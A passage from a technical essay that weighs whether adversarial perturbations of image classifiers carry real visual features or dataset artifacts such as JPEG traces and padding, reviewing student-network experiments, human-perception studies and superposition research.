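| ImageNet-9, random-target student | 49.2 | 24.8 | 24.3 | 24.6 | 28.6 | 31.4 |
| ImageNet-9, shifted-target student | 38.3 | 25.4 | 23.2 | 21.8 | 24.4 | 23.7 |

The random-target student's 21% to 23% on CIFAR-10 is about what Goh got from robust features alone, so leakage could explain it. The shifted-target student is more informative. It scored 11.1% to 14.3% on the CIFAR-10 images rebuilt with robust models, where guessing gives 10%, and 21.8% to 24.4% on ImageNet-9, where Springer and colleagues put chance at 11.1%. Including rebuilding models with weaker adversarial training, down to 1/256, the ranges widen to 11.0% to 16.6% on CIFAR-10 and 18.4% to 24.4%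 on ImageNet-9.

Springer and colleagues argue that these margins understate the role of type B patterns, because the student has also learned the visible objects under the wrong names. The rebuilt images contain those objects, which should push its accuracy below chance. The results from the ordinary rebuilding model fit this argument. Its rebuilt CIFAR-10 images still look like the randomly chosen starting images, so the visible object no longer consistently leads the student to the wrong answer, and the student is more accurate on them (31.8%) than on the originals (21.9%).

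The CIFAR-10 evidence is still weak because the table gives one figure per condition, with no spread across training runs. Sampling error on 10,000 test images is only about 0.3 points, so even 11.1% is unlikely to be due to the choice of images, but training runs vary much more than that. The agreement between columns is also weaker evidence than it seems if one student produced the whole row.

The ImageNet-9 margins are larger, but the baseline is doubtful. The 11.1% chance level assumes that every class has the same number of images, but 118 of the 203 underlying classes are dogs. If the test set kept those proportions, a student that answered "dog" for a third of the images, regardless of content, and spread its other answers evenly would score about 23%. Only insects were relabeled "dog" in the shifted-target set, so the student had no obvious reason in its training labels to favor that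 answer. Accuracies for each class would show whether it did.

How well the test excludes compression depends on the rebuilding model. Moving one coefficient per block by half a quantization step at quality 75 changes a CIFAR-10 image by about 0.08 in L2 norm. A model trained against perturbations of 1/16, or 0.0625, might still respond to that change and copy it into the rebuilt image. Models trained at 1/4 and above are less likely to do so, and the shifted-target student scored 12.8% to 14.3% with them. On ImageNet-9, shrinking the photographs to 64 pixels had already removed most of the compression trace, since an 8-pixel block in a 500-pixel photograph becomes about one pixel wide. The students there still learned something, and it is unlikely to have been the rounding pattern of JPEG blocks.

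The test offers much less protection against padding. A wide white margin is a robust feature, so an adversarially trained model can use it, and the margin can appear in the rebuilt image. If one class has such margins and they also contain a faint texture, the student could learn the texture from the perturbations and then detect traces of it in the rebuilt margins. The scheme of Springer and colleagues has no separate category for large, visible artifacts. Under their definitions, the texture would be type B because it accompanies a robust feature, even though the margin has nothing to do with the object.

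The experiment therefore modestly supports the view that some of what students learn is connected with robust features. It can't show how much of the rest is type C, because rebuilding the images removes useful detail of every kind, which could also explain why the student was less accurate on them than on the originals. Even the ordinary classifier's accuracy fell from 94.1% on the original CIFAR-10 images to 56.3% on those rebuilt with the most robust model. Springer and colleagues speculate that part of such losses comes from type C patterns disappearing as the rebuilding model gets more robust.

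### Features that stop being useful under other training methods

If non-robust features are real properties of objects, one might expect them to be useful however a network is trained. Li, Wang and colleagues tested this in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023), using three training methods that need no labels. Contrastive learning trains a network to give similar outputs for altered copies of the same image, masked image modelling trains it to fill in missing patches, and diffusion trains it to remove noise.

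They built one dataset meant to contain only robust features and another meant to contain only non-robust ones, both extracted from models trained with labels. They trained networks on each dataset by all four methods, then fitted a linear classifier to each network's output and measured its accuracy on ordinary test images. To compare methods fairly, they divided each accuracy by the accuracy the same method reached when trained on the original images. Their overall score is the worst of the four ratios:

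| Dataset | Robust features | Non-robust features |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.791 | 0.307 |
| Tiny-ImageNet | 0.672 | 0.134 |

On Tiny-ImageNet, non-robust features kept a ratio of 0.645 under training with labels but only 0.141 under diffusion. Attacks similarly transferred well between three architectures trained with labels but poorly between training methods, even when the architecture was the same. Li and colleagues conclude that non-robust features are shortcuts tied to one way of training and liken them to backdoor patterns.

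This would be evidence for artifact cues if they were the only patterns that stop being useful when a network is trained without labels. But such training doesn't specifically favor a pattern for predicting "frog", whether the pattern is a compression trace or a faint texture in a frog's skin. In the non-robust dataset, each image mostly shows an unrelated picture, with a small perturbation that matches the label. A method that fills in missing patches will mainly learn about the picture, since that accounts for nearly all the pixel values, and it may lose the perturbation before the linear classifier receives the output.

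A reverse test by Li and colleagues supports this more modest interpretation. Training on non-robust features extracted from a contrastive model on CIFAR-10 gave 60.0% accuracy with contrastive learning but only 18.7% with labels. Features from a diffusion model gave 31.1% with diffusion and 14.1% with labels. Features extracted without labels should not have shown the same pattern if the low scores had come from label-linked artifacts that only labelled training picks up. The results suggest that each method responds to its own kinds of faint detail, but they don't show whether that detail belongs to the object.

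### People who never learned the dataset

People have seen many compressed photographs, but they have no reason to associate a particular JPEG setting with cats. If a perturbation towards "cat" makes an image look more cat-like to them, the perturbation probably contains some visual features of cats.

In *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*, Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018) made perturbations that transferred strongly between networks, and passed the images through a model of early human vision. The perturbations influenced people's choices when the images appeared only briefly, for 63 milliseconds in the case of a dog altered to look like a cat. People make more errors when an image appears briefly, so the experiment could detect an influence they would normally overcome. The experiment alone cannot show whether people responded to cat-like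 features or to damage to the parts that identify a dog.

Zhou and Firestone (2019), in *Humans can decipher adversarial images*, gave people unlimited time but used much more conspicuous images. In most of their eight experiments, participants had to guess which label a network had given to an image. Between 81% and 98% of participants matched the network more often than chance. Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers (2020), in *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?*, objected that this measure counts someone who barely beats chance the same as someone who always agrees. They recalculated the results as average agreement, shown here for six of the experiments:

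| Images | Participants above chance | Average agreement | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic patterns, 2 labels | 98% | 74.2% | 50% |
| Synthetic patterns, 48 labels | 88% | 10.1% | 2.1% |
| Patterns like television static | 81% | 29.0% | 12.5% |
| Altered handwritten digits | 89% | 16.0% | 11.1% |
| Photographs with an altered corner | 87% | 73.5% | 50% |
| 3D objects with altered textures | 83% | 59.6% | 50% |

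Dujmović and colleagues also ran new experiments, in which people agreed with the network 49.8% of the time when shown ten of the synthetic patterns with four randomly chosen labels. Agreement fell to 28.5%, barely above the 25% expected from guessing, when the three wrong labels shared an obvious feature with the image, such as an orange curve. People seem to have used colour and rough shape to eliminate unlikely labels, whereas the network assigned more than 99% confidence to its label with every alternative available.

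A blog post, *An Adversarial (re)Analysis of Zhou/Firestone 2019*, found further problems in the original data. Participants answered "8" to most of the altered digits, whatever label the network had given, and some of the altered corners contained a recognisable miniature of the target, such as a fish. The post also counts only 8.4% of participants as reliably above chance on the static patterns. That figure is too low, because each person saw only eight images and had to match at least five to qualify.

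These images also differ too much from the perturbations in the student experiments to be strong evidence about them. The altered digits differed from the originals in up to 14% of their pixels, and the synthetic patterns were not made from photographs. Zhou and Firestone themselves doubt that anyone could identify the target of a tiny perturbation spread over a whole photograph.

Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues (2023) tested perturbations of that kind in *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception*. Their first experiment, like that of Elsayed and colleagues, used brief displays and changes of up to 32 grey levels. As a control, they turned each perturbation upside down before adding it, which keeps its size but breaks its alignment with the picture. The 38 participants chose the target class more often with the real perturbation, by about 4 to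 9 percentage points. Some of this effect may have come from the perturbation covering important parts of the object. In a cat-and-dog version without a time limit, the error rate was still higher with the real perturbation (13.5%) than with the control (8.9%).

The later experiments limited perturbations to 2, 4, 8 or 16 grey levels, had about 390 participants each, and set no time limit. People saw two versions of the same photograph and chose the one that looked more like a given class. In one experiment, the other version had the same perturbation flipped from left to right. People chose the version aimed at the given class about 55 to 57% of the time, averaged over the four limits, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

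Another experiment is harder to attribute to compression or padding cues. It compared two versions of the same image perturbed towards different classes, such as an omelette altered towards "cat" and the same omelette altered towards "truck". People sometimes chose which version looked more like a cat, and sometimes which looked more like a truck. A general preference for the sharper or less distorted image would lead to the same choice for both questions, but people's choices changed with the question. The average bias was again about 5 to 7 points.

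At the smallest limit, 2 grey levels, people's choices matched the attack in 52% of these trials, while those of a network not used to make the perturbations matched it in 85.3%. Changing every value in a 256 × 256 image by 2 levels gives an L2 distance of about 3.5, close to the limit of 3 that Ilyas and colleagues used on Restricted ImageNet. So perturbations of about that size can contain something people associate with the target class, though it affects people far less than networks.

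Every class pair set an animal against a manufactured object (sheep and chair, dog and bottle, cat and truck, elephant and clock), so a difference as simple as rough versus smooth texture could have produced the bias in all four. Texture is a visual feature, but a compression cue might imitate it. If the training photographs of bottles were more heavily compressed than those of dogs, a perturbation towards "bottle" might remove fine detail and, by coincidence, make the image look more like a bottle to people. Pairs of similar objects, or of animals with similar coats, would be a stricter test.

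How much people perceive in a perturbation also depends on the network that produced it. Veerabadran and colleagues compared perturbations from a convolutional network with those from a self-attention network, which can relate distant parts of an image directly. The networks had the same training data and almost the same accuracy. With perturbations limited to 16 levels, people chose the self-attention version as more like the target class about 10 to 13 points above chance. Its perturbations also followed the edges in the photographs more closely. Both networks had access to any artifact cues in the training data, so a perturbation's visible content does not depend on the dataset alone.

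None of these studies trained a student on the perturbations it showed to people. A 2-point bias shows that some visual content is present, but it cannot be used to estimate how much of a student's accuracy comes from that content. People may miss most of the visual content because of the limits of their eyesight, or the rest of the perturbation may not be visual content.

### Interference between features

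Recent work uses superposition to explain how a perturbation could work without resembling its target. Superposition is the idea that a network represents more features than it has dimensions by giving them overlapping directions, so that raising one feature slightly raises or lowers others. *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) found that small models became more vulnerable to attack as they packed in more features, but it is tentative about how far this explains adversarial examples in practice.

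Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, worked out what an attack should do in a simple linear network. To move an image from class j to class k, the best L2 perturbation changes the evidence for each class i in proportion to

$$w_i\cdot(w_k-w_j)$$

where w is the direction that represents a class. Take an invented network with two dimensions, where "aeroplane" is (1, 0), "dog" is (0, 1) and "ship" is (0.6, −0.8). An attack from "dog" to "aeroplane" raises the evidence for an aeroplane by 1 unit and lowers that for a dog by 1, but raises the evidence for a ship by 1.4. About half of the squared size of this perturbation goes to ship features, though neither class involved is a ship.

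In the synthetic tasks, attacks closely followed the predicted direction. They transferred between separately trained models 5% of the time when the input features were uncorrelated and 98% of the time when strong correlations forced the models into the same arrangement. When the network had as many dimensions as classes, all 1,000 attempted attacks failed.

The results for image classifiers are weaker. Stevinson and colleagues trained vision transformers on CIFAR-10 with a narrow layer just before the final classification. The correlation between the predicted and actual effects of each attack on classes other than its source and target was 0.89 when this layer had two dimensions, but 0.16 when it had ten. The two-dimensional network was only 58.7% accurate on clean images. Ordinary CIFAR-10 classifiers have hundreds of dimensions or more at this point, so overlap between class directions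 probably explains little of their vulnerability unless strong regularisation reduces the number of dimensions they use. Features may still overlap in earlier layers. Stevinson and colleagues claim that superposition is sufficient for vulnerability, but not that it is necessary.

Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, suggest that superposition may be the main cause of adversarial examples, but acknowledge that they cannot measure how much it contributes in real networks. In toy models with 100 features and 20 hidden units, they found that more superposition made models easier to attack and that adversarial training reduced superposition. They could test only the second relationship in a ResNet-18 trained on ImageNet, and only indirectly. They found that sparse autoencoders, which try to separate a network's overlapping features, reconstructed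 the activity of robust models more accurately than that of non-robust ones.

Gorton and Lewis also propose that the student results occur because perturbations contain interfering combinations of useful features. They did not test this, and interference alone seems insufficient to explain the results. In the invented network, a student would be trained on ship features labelled "aeroplane", which would make it worse at classifying real photographs of ships. The part of the perturbation that really is evidence for an aeroplane would help it. The student might also benefit if it developed the same feature overlaps as the source model, which correlations in the shared training data make more likely.

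Superposition is not evidence for visual features over artifact cues, since either can overlap with a class direction. But it weakens inferences from the content of a perturbation. An attack towards "aeroplane" could add a compression trace because the network represents the trace in a direction close to "aeroplane", even if aeroplane photographs have no unusual compression. The trace would affect the source model but would not help a student classify clean photographs.

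### How far a weak cue could take a student

An attack can favour a cue that is nearly useless for classification, and the best case for artifact cues starts from this fact. If the cue in the two-feature example instead averages only +0.001 in one class and −0.001 in the other, with a standard deviation of 0.01, it predicts the right class just 54% of the time. Its weight is its average divided by its variance, or 0.001/0.0001 = 10, the same as before, so the attack still puts 99% of its squared size on the cue. Perturbations could therefore be full of compression traces even if compression is only weakly associated with class in ImageNet.

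JPEG settings are only one kind of artifact. Resizing, cameras, earlier compression and margins can each predict the label a little, and together they may predict it fairly well. Camera settings were much more strongly associated with the content of web images than JPEG settings are with class in ImageNet.

The same example also supplies the best argument for visual features. A random-target student trained on those perturbations would rely mainly on the cue, which is nearly uninformative in clean images. As in the original example, it would also give shape a negative weight, lowering its accuracy on clean images from the 54% that the cue alone allows to about 52%. An attack can make a cue prominent in the perturbed images without making it more predictive in the test set, so artifact cues can explain a student's high accuracy only if they predict the class well in ordinary photographs.

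JPEG settings almost certainly don't explain how a student reaches 64.4% accuracy on Restricted ImageNet when every visible object in its training images has the wrong label. Their association with class in ImageNet is weak, and even when Stojnić and colleagues tied compression completely to class in the comparison images, the accuracy of an ordinary ResNet-50 changed by only 2.7 points. Fine detail in fur, feathers and insect wings is a more plausible source for most of the student's accuracy. An audit could still change this judgement if it showed that a classifier given only the file records or only the borders can predict the nine groups well.

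The argument is weaker for CIFAR-10, because margins and differences in resizing could predict the class and there are no file records to check them against. But if a classifier given only the image borders scored little above the 10% expected by chance, padding could not explain much of the shifted-target student's 43.7% accuracy.
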